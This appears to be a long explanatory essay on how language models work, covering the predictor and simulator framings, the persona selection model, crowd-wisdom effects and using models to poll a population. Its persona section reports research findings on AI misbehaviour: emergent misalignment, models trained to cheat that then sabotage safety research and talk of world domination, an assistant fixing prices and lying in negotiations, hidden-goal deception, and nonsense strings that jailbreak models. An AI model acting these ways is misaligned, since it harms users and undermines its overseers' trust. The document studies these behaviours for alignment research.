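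The post also gives everyday examples. Scientists report what their experiment found, while a model has to predict the finding before reading it. People make slips of the tongue without effort, but predicting a particular slip requires knowing the speaker very well. An actress who can convincingly play someone's mistakes isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person. Writers may also spend days on a passage that a model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of layers of computation for each token.

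Shai and colleagues explain, in the theory behind their transformer experiments, that predicting a process often takes a much larger mechanism than generating it. Their task with two random digits and a comparison takes five hidden states to generate but 36 belief states to predict. The three-state process has infinitely many belief states, which form a fractal.

Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are predictors, not imitators or simulators. But the formula for hidden sources can account for his examples. In the primes example, the hidden source includes the pair of numbers the writer had in mind. Anyone who knew the pair could continue the line at once, so all the difficulty lies in P(source | text), the probability of the source given the text. His objection does rule out a naive version of the framing, in which a model only has to repeat what the writer did, because the writer multiplied the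 primes and the model would have to factor their product.

A model's training loss can keep falling as it learns to predict text better than a person could. Training therefore rewards more than resemblance to human writers, which removes one reason we might expect progress to stop at the human level. Real models may still not pass that level, because training may never produce an ability that the objective would reward.

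Several readers who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this narrower claim but disputed the wording around it. One suggested that the post was a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim and then asserts a bolder one, because the examples show that the training task is prediction while the title is about what the trained networks are. Critics also objected that Yudkowsky's statement that the task is harder than being a human doesn't specify how well anyone has to do it. Nobody can predict the web almost perfectly or play perfect chess, but doing either as well as a typical person is easier. A defender replied that the point was only that the training task includes problems people can't solve.

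*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction in reply to people who dismiss AI as mere next-token prediction. It argues that, at the level where language models are next-token predictors, people are predictors too, of what their senses will register next. If this is right, "predictor" describes what training rewards, and "simulator" can still describe what the trained model does with a prompt.

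### What would count against the framing

A reviewer in the comments on janus's essay makes a different objection, that the framing gives people little to check. If a simulator is anything that repeatedly turns one state into the next, nearly every program with a loop is a simulator. The reviewer mentions AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which plays out possible games move by move to choose its next move. Even the file-compression program gzip would qualify, since researchers have used it to continue half-finished photographs, though with poor results.

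A defender of the essay answered that AlphaZero lacks the property that matters. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero will play strong moves but won't continue in Carlsen's style, because its training rewarded winning. Training a model to predict games would reward learning how Carlsen plays. The defender also conceded that the framing is no more accurate than thinking about next-token prediction directly, and that its benefit is making some thoughts easier to have. janus has since agreed that most of the essay is obvious.

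The framing's testable claims come from the argument about hidden sources. If that argument is right, changing a hint about who is speaking should change the answer, as it did with Pat. Each text a model writes should also be more consistent internally than with the model's other texts, as in Andreas's encyclopaedia. A base model that gave the same answers no matter who seemed to be writing would count against the framing. So would a trained network that predicted Shai's sequences well without any trace of the ideal beliefs.

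These predictions give the direction of an effect but rarely its size. The table of writers yields 0.52 for "round" only because it supplies every share and chance. For a real prompt, nobody knows how many kinds of writer there are or how often each would have written the prompt, so the formula gives no number to compare with the model's.

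## The assistant as a simulated character

The argument from prediction fits base models best, but most people use only post-trained assistants. A network that no longer purely predicts text may also have stopped simulating characters.

Marks and colleagues think a language model is still playing a character in a chat after post-training, though post-training changes which character it plays. They published this theory in February 2026 as the persona selection model, and they credit the idea to janus, Andreas and Shanahan, among others.

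### One character out of many

According to the theory, a base model has learned to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and robots. When a dialogue has a speaker labelled "Assistant", the model's predictions reflect many hypotheses about that speaker, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs a message with a reply and serves as evidence about the Assistant. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that reply become more probable, and the others become less probable. The hidden-source formula also describes this update, except that the evidence now changes the model's weights.

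A range of possible Assistants still remains, and the conversation can shift it. A prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can lead a model to comply too. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating the examples as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant agrees to everything.

The theory also allows for the Assistant to gain new skills and for the model to sometimes stop simulating the Assistant altogether. No character in the training text knows the format that Anthropic uses for calling software tools, so the model has to learn during post-training that the Assistant knows it. When a user's message contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped simulating the Assistant and replied with the rest of a computer program, apparently because such brackets are common in code.

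### What insecure code implies about its author

The theory lets us predict the effects of training by asking what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular message. Training on that reply should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on examples of insecure code. In one example, a user supplies an unfinished program for a health app. The assistant adds a line that loads insurance data using a function documented as unsafe for untrusted data, and it doesn't mention the risk. After this training, models generated statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations.

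A made-up calculation shows how the rule would produce this. Suppose there are only three hypotheses about the Assistant, and each training example shows it adding a security flaw that nobody asked for.

| Character | Share before training | Chance of adding the flaw | Share after one example | Share after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 90% | 1% | 27% | under 0.1% |
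| Well-meaning but careless | 9% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 60% | 18% | 75% |

If the user's message asks for the flaw, all three characters would probably add it, so their shares should hardly change. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the user's message to request it, the broad misalignment disappeared. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same pattern with cheating. Training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and talk of world domination, unless the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

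This is good evidence that the code alone doesn't cause the effect. But the result can also be explained without characters. A model that already follows instructions needs to change little when it is told to include the flaw, so the training may alter it less.

That explanation doesn't account for a stranger result from the same line of research. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. A writer from that period would use those names and give those answers, and it is hard to think of anything else that connects the two.

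In the comments on the post, a reader complained that the theory's supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If the models had stayed friendly, supporters could have pointed out that most people who write insecure code are poorly trained rather than malicious. One of the post's authors replied that the examples look deliberate. By his estimate, about a sixth of them insert, unasked, a command that gives every user full access to a file. He added that the rarity of malicious coders doesn't matter, because the comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, and that emergent misalignment was part of what had persuaded him of the theory. The reader still suspected that the explanation relied on hindsight, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

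In the made-up table, carelessness is still the most likely explanation after one example, so the reader is right at that point. But each example triples the odds of malice against carelessness, and after three, malice is more likely. A low starting share therefore does little to keep malice from becoming the most likely explanation over a long training run. If the careless coder's chance of adding the flaw were 70% instead of 20%, malice would become less likely with each example. Without measurements of these chances, the theory can fit either result, so the reader's complaint is fair for insecure code. The literal version also predicts too large an effect. A long run of such examples should make the Assistant malicious nearly all the time, but the author's reply describes broadly malicious behaviour in these models as quite rare.

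### Traces of characters inside the network

If post-training selects a character, the base model should already contain traces of that character. The same internal activity should also appear when the model writes as the Assistant and when it writes a similar person in a story.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) looked for such activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, several features became more active in the misaligned versions of the model. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature. The model behaved worse when this feature was strengthened and better when it was suppressed. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary training text.

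Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination. The search shows what the features respond to, but showing that the stories created them would require training a model without those stories.

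Chen and colleagues (2025) measured traits more directly, with what they call persona vectors. Anthropic's *persona vectors* page gives the motive, which was that developers understood little about where a chatbot's character comes from. One of its examples is xAI's Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". The calculation starts from a description of a trait, such as "evil". Researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, record the network's activity for each, and subtract one average from the other:

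v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding a positive multiple of v to the network's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple weakens it. Prompts and training data both move a network along the same vector, which is the important result for the persona selection model. Using a system prompt to request an evil character and training on examples that imply one have similar effects inside the network, as we would expect if training works like a permanent prompt.

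*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu and co-authors, describes a direction with the Assistant at one extreme, near helpful human professionals. Pushing a model the other way seems to make it "forget" that it is an AI assistant. Emotional conversations can also move it that way unintentionally. The same axis exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Similarly, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in base training still steer the finished assistant.

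So post-training reuses much of what the base model learned. The theory predicts this, but the finding supports it less than it may seem to. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions are as easy to read from the activity of base models as from that of assistants, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. But any network that predicts human writing well needs some representation of emotion, whether or not the assistant built from it is a character. Steering experiments are similarly limited, because they show that a direction can change behaviour but not that ordinary answers depend on it.

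Post-training also creates some new features. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These were often involved in refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. They warn that people may find features inherited from human text easier to interpret than those created by post-training. If so, researchers will overestimate how much the post-trained model reuses inherited features.

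### A thinly written part

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that the Assistant character was at first left almost entirely unwritten. In early prompts, a base model had to continue conversations with a kind of AI that didn't exist yet. The prompts conveyed a helpful manner but very little about who was being helpful or why, and models filled the gap partly with what people had written about AI.

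Marks and colleagues give examples of what fills such gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a warning not to reveal its secret goal but left the goal blank, and the model filled in "making paperclips". Claude's training probably did not reward an interest in paperclips, but making them is a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

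Kind (2025) replied in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are much the same, since one body can speak as several characters, as in improvised theatre. The comparison makes the Assistant less peculiar, but a person's hunger and tiredness persist through a change of character, and it isn't obvious that a language model has anything equivalent.

The gap matters because good behaviour during training doesn't determine what fills it. A reader of nostalgebraist's essay pointed out that many characters would pass the same training, including some that only pretend to share their developers' aims. On this view, stories about AI affect which of those characters a model ends up with. Another reader agreed with most of the essay but doubted that discussing future alignment problems has much effect.

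Earlier work had suggested that training on descriptions alone can change a model's behavior. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model it was Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of discussion about AI in the base training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Extra documents about misaligned AI led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these effects but didn't remove them. The documents were synthetic and deliberately overrepresented, so the experiment shows that such text can affect a model's behaviour, but it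 doesn't measure how much the existing discussion has affected today's largest models.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) went further and wrote the character into the training text. The team started with 500 billion tokens from the collection used for Olmo 3. In about a tenth of the documents, another language model inserted a short first-person comment that judged the preceding text against a written set of principles. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The team then post-trained the models on conversations written in the same voice.

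To find out whether timing mattered, the team gave some models the comments throughout base training and others the same comments only near the end. It then tested both groups on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, such as whether to report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Models that had seen the comments from the start chose the risky option less often than the late group, by about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for one with 3 billion, which had also trained on five times as much text. The late comments worked at least as well for helping models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

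This is better evidence for the persona selection model than emergent misalignment is, because the team designed the intervention with the theory in mind before anyone knew the result. It also shows that post-training has to connect the Assistant to the prepared character, since the benefits shrank when the conversations didn't match that character.

But the same special marker introduced the comments in base training and the assistant's replies later. The models may therefore have learned how text after that marker should sound, rather than anything as rich as a persona. The dilemmas are evidence against the narrowest version of this explanation, though the test only compared the probabilities of two fixed answers and didn't have the models act on their choices.

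### Mistakes no character would make

Assistants sometimes behave in ways that don't resemble anybody. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it checked the sum in its private reasoning and found it correct. It then replied that the sum was incorrect, immediately corrected itself, and apologised for the confusion. Other assistants have reversed themselves in similar ways, but people who write on the internet rarely do this over a simple sum.

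Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to how the model portrays the assistant. They imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Either way, the author is still writing a character. The mistake would count against the theory only if the line had a purpose other than portraying the character, such as sending a coded message. They think the same is true of most odd mistakes by assistants, including miscounted letters.

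This is a reasonable explanation for miscounted letters, because the model lacks direct access to them. It works less well for 3 + 5, since the model had just done the sum correctly. They suggest that the model was combining two inconsistent versions of the Assistant, one who knows arithmetic and one who says "No" to simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A reader offered a simpler explanation, that "No" is a good first guess because most statements of the form X + Y = Z are false. Another reader replied that this may not be true of the sums people ask about.

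The same difficulty arises with nonsense strings, found by automated search, that can make a model comply with a harmful request. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string gives the model any information about the Assistant's character. They compare its effect to getting a story's author drunk. A reader asked why it shouldn't count instead as persuading the author to change the character. The theory is compatible with either interpretation, which is a problem for testing it.

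In *R2A*, a method for training personas, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) use one probability distribution for which persona a model selects for a task and a separate one for what it writes given that persona. They note that nobody can observe the selection directly. A strange answer could therefore come from choosing an unsuitable character or from playing a suitable one badly, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

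If any human-like behaviour counts as support for the theory and any other behaviour counts as bad acting, nothing an assistant writes can refute the theory. The reply about execution is therefore weak without outside evidence. For example, if saying "No" to sums is a trait of the Assistant, the habit should weaken when the same model writes dialogue for a maths teacher in a novel. If it persists across characters, it is probably a trait of the network. Experiments that change the training text, as Tice's and Minder's did, also avoid the problem, because their results could have contradicted the theory.

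### Whether the network has aims of its own

When instructed to maximise profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but they leave open whether all goal-directed behaviour of this kind comes from the Assistant persona.

On the operating system view, the network runs the Assistant character much as a computer runs a program, and has no aims of its own. The opposite view is illustrated by a popular cartoon of a shoggoth, a tentacled alien, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own, possibly alien, goals and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them, so understanding the Assistant perfectly wouldn't be enough to predict what the system will do.

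An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between personas. If training rewards a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the model might learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cares about it.

Dishonesty could arise in the same way. A network might have one persona called Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and another called Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so no character would be lying, but the system would still mislead the user. A reader suggested building both versions and checking whether a lie detector trained on the dishonest Alice also catches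 the switch to Bob.

Some evidence suggests that the network has no goals of its own. Outside a chat, assistants write much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. If the network had goals, they might have shown up here. This is weak evidence, though, because an agent hiding its goals would have no reason to reveal them in a data file.

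A coin-flip experiment shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own words. The researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sum about dice if a coin landed heads, or a request for a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped which side of the coin went with which task, whereas the base model usually split about evenly between heads and tails.

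Pure text prediction wouldn't favor the coin landing the way Claude would like, so the result rules out the strictest operating system view, in which post-training changes only the network's representation of the Assistant. The preference is still the Assistant's, so the result doesn't show that the network has alien goals. The Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, or the network may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like.

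How much of a model's behaviour its persona explains matters for safety. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* analyses three common alignment techniques and concludes that what each one achieves depends on this.

How well the theory describes the assistant may also change with more training. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters because that is easier than building something new, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for many purposes. Their impression is that the theory did not become less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. But they also cite small models that apparently learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, so abilities can come from post-training itself, and goals might too.

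*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly right for today's assistants, but argues that it will fail for systems much more intelligent than people. Much of a reasoning model's skill lies in producing several answers, comparing them and choosing one, which has little to do with character. No training text was written by a kind superintelligence, so a model that becomes superintelligent has to extrapolate, and may not do so as people would wish. A reader objected that people who made themselves far more intelligent would have no example to follow either. Another expected that the motives training had already strengthened would persist, and that the model would not suddenly start imitating something new.

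In a similar exchange in the comments on the persona selection model, a reader argued that enough reinforcement learning would distort the Assistant rather than replace it, until the distinction between the character and the network broke down. One author asked whether the reader meant something descended from the Assistant that no longer resembled anyone in the training text, and the reader said yes. For a system like that, asking what sort of character would give a particular reply would no longer help much, because the training text would contain no such character.

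## The model as a crowd: mixtures, averages and majority answers

The crowd framing is based on the many people who wrote the training text. "Crowd" can mean at least three things, which lead to different predictions. In a mixture, each output sounds like one of the writers. In an average, each output blends the writers and may match none of them. A majority answer is what most of the writers would say.

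### Ten writers and a boiled egg

Suppose ten people have written about how long to boil an egg. Six like a soft yolk and say 6 minutes, and four like a hard yolk and say 11. The average of their answers is 8 minutes, which nobody recommended. The majority answer is 6. A model that acts as a mixture of the ten gives 6 minutes on about six runs out of ten and 11 minutes on the rest.

Sampling from a base model at a temperature of 1 produces the mixture. A base model learns how often each continuation occurs, so one trained on these ten writers would give "6" a probability of 60% and "11" a probability of 40%. In the hidden-source formula, each writer has a weight of one tenth, so the model's probability for an answer is the average of the ten writers' probabilities. None of them gives any probability to "8", the average of their answers, so the model doesn't either. As with the encyclopaedist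 and the conspiracist, once the software has drawn an answer, the rest of the text is likely to stay with one kind of writer.

The criticism that a chatbot's prose is the average of the internet is literally false of a base model sampled at a temperature of 1. It is closer to true of deployed assistants, because their settings usually favour the most likely tokens, but this makes their output more like a majority answer than an average. Post-training also changes an assistant's probabilities, so they needn't match how often any group of writers would give each answer.

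### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature turns a mixture into a majority answer. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and each writer gives the right one with a probability of 0.4 and each of the three wrong ones with a probability of 0.2.

At a temperature of 1, the model is right 40% of the time, exactly as often as any of the writers. At 0.5, where the exponent 1/T is 2, the right answer's share becomes

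0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%.

At a temperature of 0.25, the exponent is 4 and the share of correct answers rises to 84%. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, even though the model learned only from people who are usually wrong.

Now suppose many of the writers share a misconception. The right answer still has a probability of 0.4, but one wrong answer has 0.45 and the other two have 0.075 each.

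| Temperature | Right, if errors are spread evenly | Right, if one error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 24% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The writers are as accurate as before, but now they tend to make the same mistake. Lowering the temperature slightly still helps a little, because it removes the rare mistakes. Lowering it further makes that shared mistake more and more likely.

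A low temperature improves on the writers only if their errors are weakly correlated, so that knowing one writer's mistake barely helps predict another's. More precisely, the right answer has to be more common than any single wrong answer. It doesn't have to come from more than half the writers, so "majority" is slightly inexact.

The same condition applies to ordinary votes. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), errors tend to cancel out in a majority vote if they are uncorrelated and every voter does better than guessing. For example, if three independent voters are each wrong 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With correlated errors, the majority can be wrong more often than the average voter, but not more than twice as often, because at least half the voters must be wrong whenever the majority is.

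Sampling at low temperature also differs from a real vote because it favors the most common next token, which may not begin the most common answer. Suppose three of the soft-yolk writers begin with "6 minutes" and the other three with "about 6 minutes", while all four hard-yolk writers begin with "11 minutes". The most common first token is then "11", so at a temperature near zero the software picks it, although six of the ten writers recommend 6 minutes. Sampling many complete answers and counting how many recommend each time would avoid this.

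### Chess players who lose to their own imitator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model could really outperform the people it learned from in this way. They first proved that it can't happen at a temperature of 1 if every writer is equally likely to answer any given question. The model's expected score is then the average of the writers' scores, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. With a low enough temperature it becomes possible, provided that the most common answers score better than the best writer. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but both pick the likeliest answer in the limit.)

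The researchers trained small transformers with 50 million weights on games from the chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without the rules or a view of the board, and had to predict the next character. To rate each model, the researchers played it 300 times against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

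At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the best players it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer blunders. A weak player often makes reasonable moves until one serious mistake loses the game. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move will be the most common in many positions. Their analysis of 100 games supports this explanation, with the lowest temperature raising the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

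The model trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. The researchers think its training data lacked variety. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 chose more similar moves than players rated up to 1000. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. A small network playing without a board may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 on any data, since both successful models stopped there too.

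The chess result also doesn't require a crowd of different people. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained on a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random can outperform that expert when sampled at a low temperature. The researchers suggest that weak players are mostly stronger players who make random mistakes. If so, the model may have removed those mistakes without combining what different players knew.

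The vote is literal only early in a game. After about the fifteenth move, nearly every position is unique, so the training data contains only one player's move for it and no others to compare. The network has to recognise that the position resembles others. The researchers also say that their results show a model removing errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

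### Specialists who write about what they know

People often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't explain every case in which a model knows more than any of its writers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways this can happen. In skill denoising, the model removes the writers' errors. In skill selection, it answers each question as the relevant specialists would. In skill generalisation, it combines what different specialists know to answer a question that none of them could.

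To study these separately, the team built a fictional world from a network of facts in Wikidata, a public database. They had a language model replace the names with invented ones, so that no existing model could already know the answers. They then created simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, and had them write paragraphs of simple sentences about people and places in this world. They trained language models on these paragraphs and had the models complete the facts.

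In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. After training on 100 such experts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20%.

The number of experts matters because it determines how widely the false answers spread. With 100 experts, about 20 know any given fact, and the other 80 split among many wrong names. With five experts, typically only one knows the fact, and the other four may each give a different answer, so the right answer has no lead.

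Selection can work without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time about their own subject and 10% of the time about the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 50%. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that samples from the mixture also scores 50%. But if each specialist writes 90% of the text on their own subject, the model's score rises to

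0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

The proof about temperature 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone writes about everything equally often. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two experts, selection requires that the expert who is better on a question, on balance, writes more about it.

They tested this by dividing the facts into 5,000 areas and giving each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the world. A setting controlled how strictly experts kept to the areas they knew. Accuracy rose with that strictness, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect. Such specialization is more plausible for real text than the random errors in the denoising experiment, because lawyers do write more about law than other people do. However, many people also write confidently about subjects they don't understand, and the simulation doesn't measure how often.

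Generalisation was harder. Each test question combined two facts known to different experts. One might ask for the capital of a person's country of birth, where one expert knows the country and another the capital. The team trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights on 80,000 two-fact questions that one expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

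When the model could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy exceeded 60%. Abreu and colleagues explain that naming the country first turns the problem back into selection, because each of the two facts was known to some expert. Without that step, no expert gave the right answer, so neither a mixture nor a majority of the experts' answers could have produced it.

### A crowd inside one model

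Asking one model the same question many times also produces a sort of crowd. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked ten models to estimate quantities such as the number of marbles that fill a one-cup measure. They took 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and combined them in different ways. The table gives the average error over 15 questions as a multiple of the true number, so an error of 1 means a guess was off by 100%.

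| Who guessed | Median | Most common guess | Mean | One answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,587.59 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | not applicable |

The mean of the crowd's guesses did badly because a few absurd guesses can shift it by any amount. They have little effect on the median. Several of these errors are very uncertain, and the method made little difference for GPT-4. Still, the gap between the most common guess and the single answer at temperature 0 shows that counting complete answers can give a very different result from picking the most likely token at each step.

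Repeated answers from one model are not independent, because the model tends to make the same mistakes each time. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which deals with competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. An obvious remedy is to tell each attempt to use a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, but the paper reports that this didn't work.

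### A crowd of models

Combining models from different developers should help more if those models make different mistakes. An early test in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) looked promising. It compared the median forecast of twelve models from 2023 with that of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions in a live forecasting tournament.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models' median scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

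But GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to, though with only 31 questions this may have been luck. The models also leaned towards "yes", a bias that a median can't remove if most of them share it. Their average forecast was 57%, although only 14 of the 31 questions resolved "yes".

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested the idea again with 15 newer models and 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The questions had already been settled, so the models' training text might have contained some of the answers, a problem called contamination. The problem turned out to be large. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training data ended, but only 44% of those settled afterwards.

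Contamination also distorted comparisons between models. On the original set of 208 questions, the small models that Douven ran locally had an error 35.8% higher than the large commercial ones. On the 94 questions settled after every model's training had ended, the gap was only 8.9%. Much of the larger models' apparent skill at forecasting probably came from having the outcomes in their training data.

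On those 94 questions, averaging the models' forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.313, and taking the median gave 0.343. Both are worse than always answering 50%. Douven then used earlier questions to learn how much weight to give each model. The best weighted combination scored 0.241, which beat every individual model but was only slightly better than always answering 50%.

The learned weights correlated more strongly with the independence of a model's errors (rank correlation 0.48) than with its accuracy (−0.08). Douven takes this as a sign that the method draws on the crowd rather than picking out its best members. With only 15 models, however, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The method also differs from a vote because nine of the models received negative weights, so the combined forecast went down when those models gave an event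 a higher probability. Negative weights are a useful way to exploit a model's bias.

The market did much better than the models. Even with its prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, the market's error on the original 208 questions was about half that of the models' average forecast. Douven argues that this doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a market is harder to beat than a tournament. The tournament's median combined forecasts that volunteers had made separately, whereas traders in a market keep reacting to news and to one another.

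Other measurements also find little independence between models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for repeated attempts, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

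Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a case in which a shared factor affects every model's chance of being wrong on a question. As the number of models grows, the share that is wrong settles at a level set by that factor. If that level is above half, the majority ends up wrong.

Majority voting helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a vote could not identify which one.

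*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes, so better models may not make a more varied crowd. Models from the same family often agreed, but so did some with no publicly known connection. This may be partly because developers train on much of the same web text, and some, like the Olmo 3 team, also train on answers from other companies' models. If so, a vote among fifteen models may count many of the same writers fifteen times.

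## How faithfully models represent a population

If a language model combines the writing of many people, researchers should be able to poll it like a population. They have been trying this since at least 2022, because surveys of real people are slow and expensive. The results depend on what they compare and on whether they poll a base model or an assistant.

### How to poll a model

The procedure imitates an ordinary survey. A researcher starts with a list of respondents, ideally real people who have already answered the questions. For each one, the researcher writes a short description, such as "a 70-year-old retired teacher in Ohio", gives it to the model with the survey question, and records the reply. If the question is multiple choice, the researcher can instead record the probability the model assigns to each option. The researcher then compares the distribution of the model's answers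 with that of the people's answers.

A simulated population can match the real one in one respect and differ in another. Suppose four people rate their trust in a local newspaper from 1 to 5, and four simulations generate ratings meant to match theirs.

| | Ana, 25 | Ben, 28 | Carla, 70 | Dev, 74 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | |
| Simulation A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No spread at all |
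| Simulation B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | No differences within an age group |
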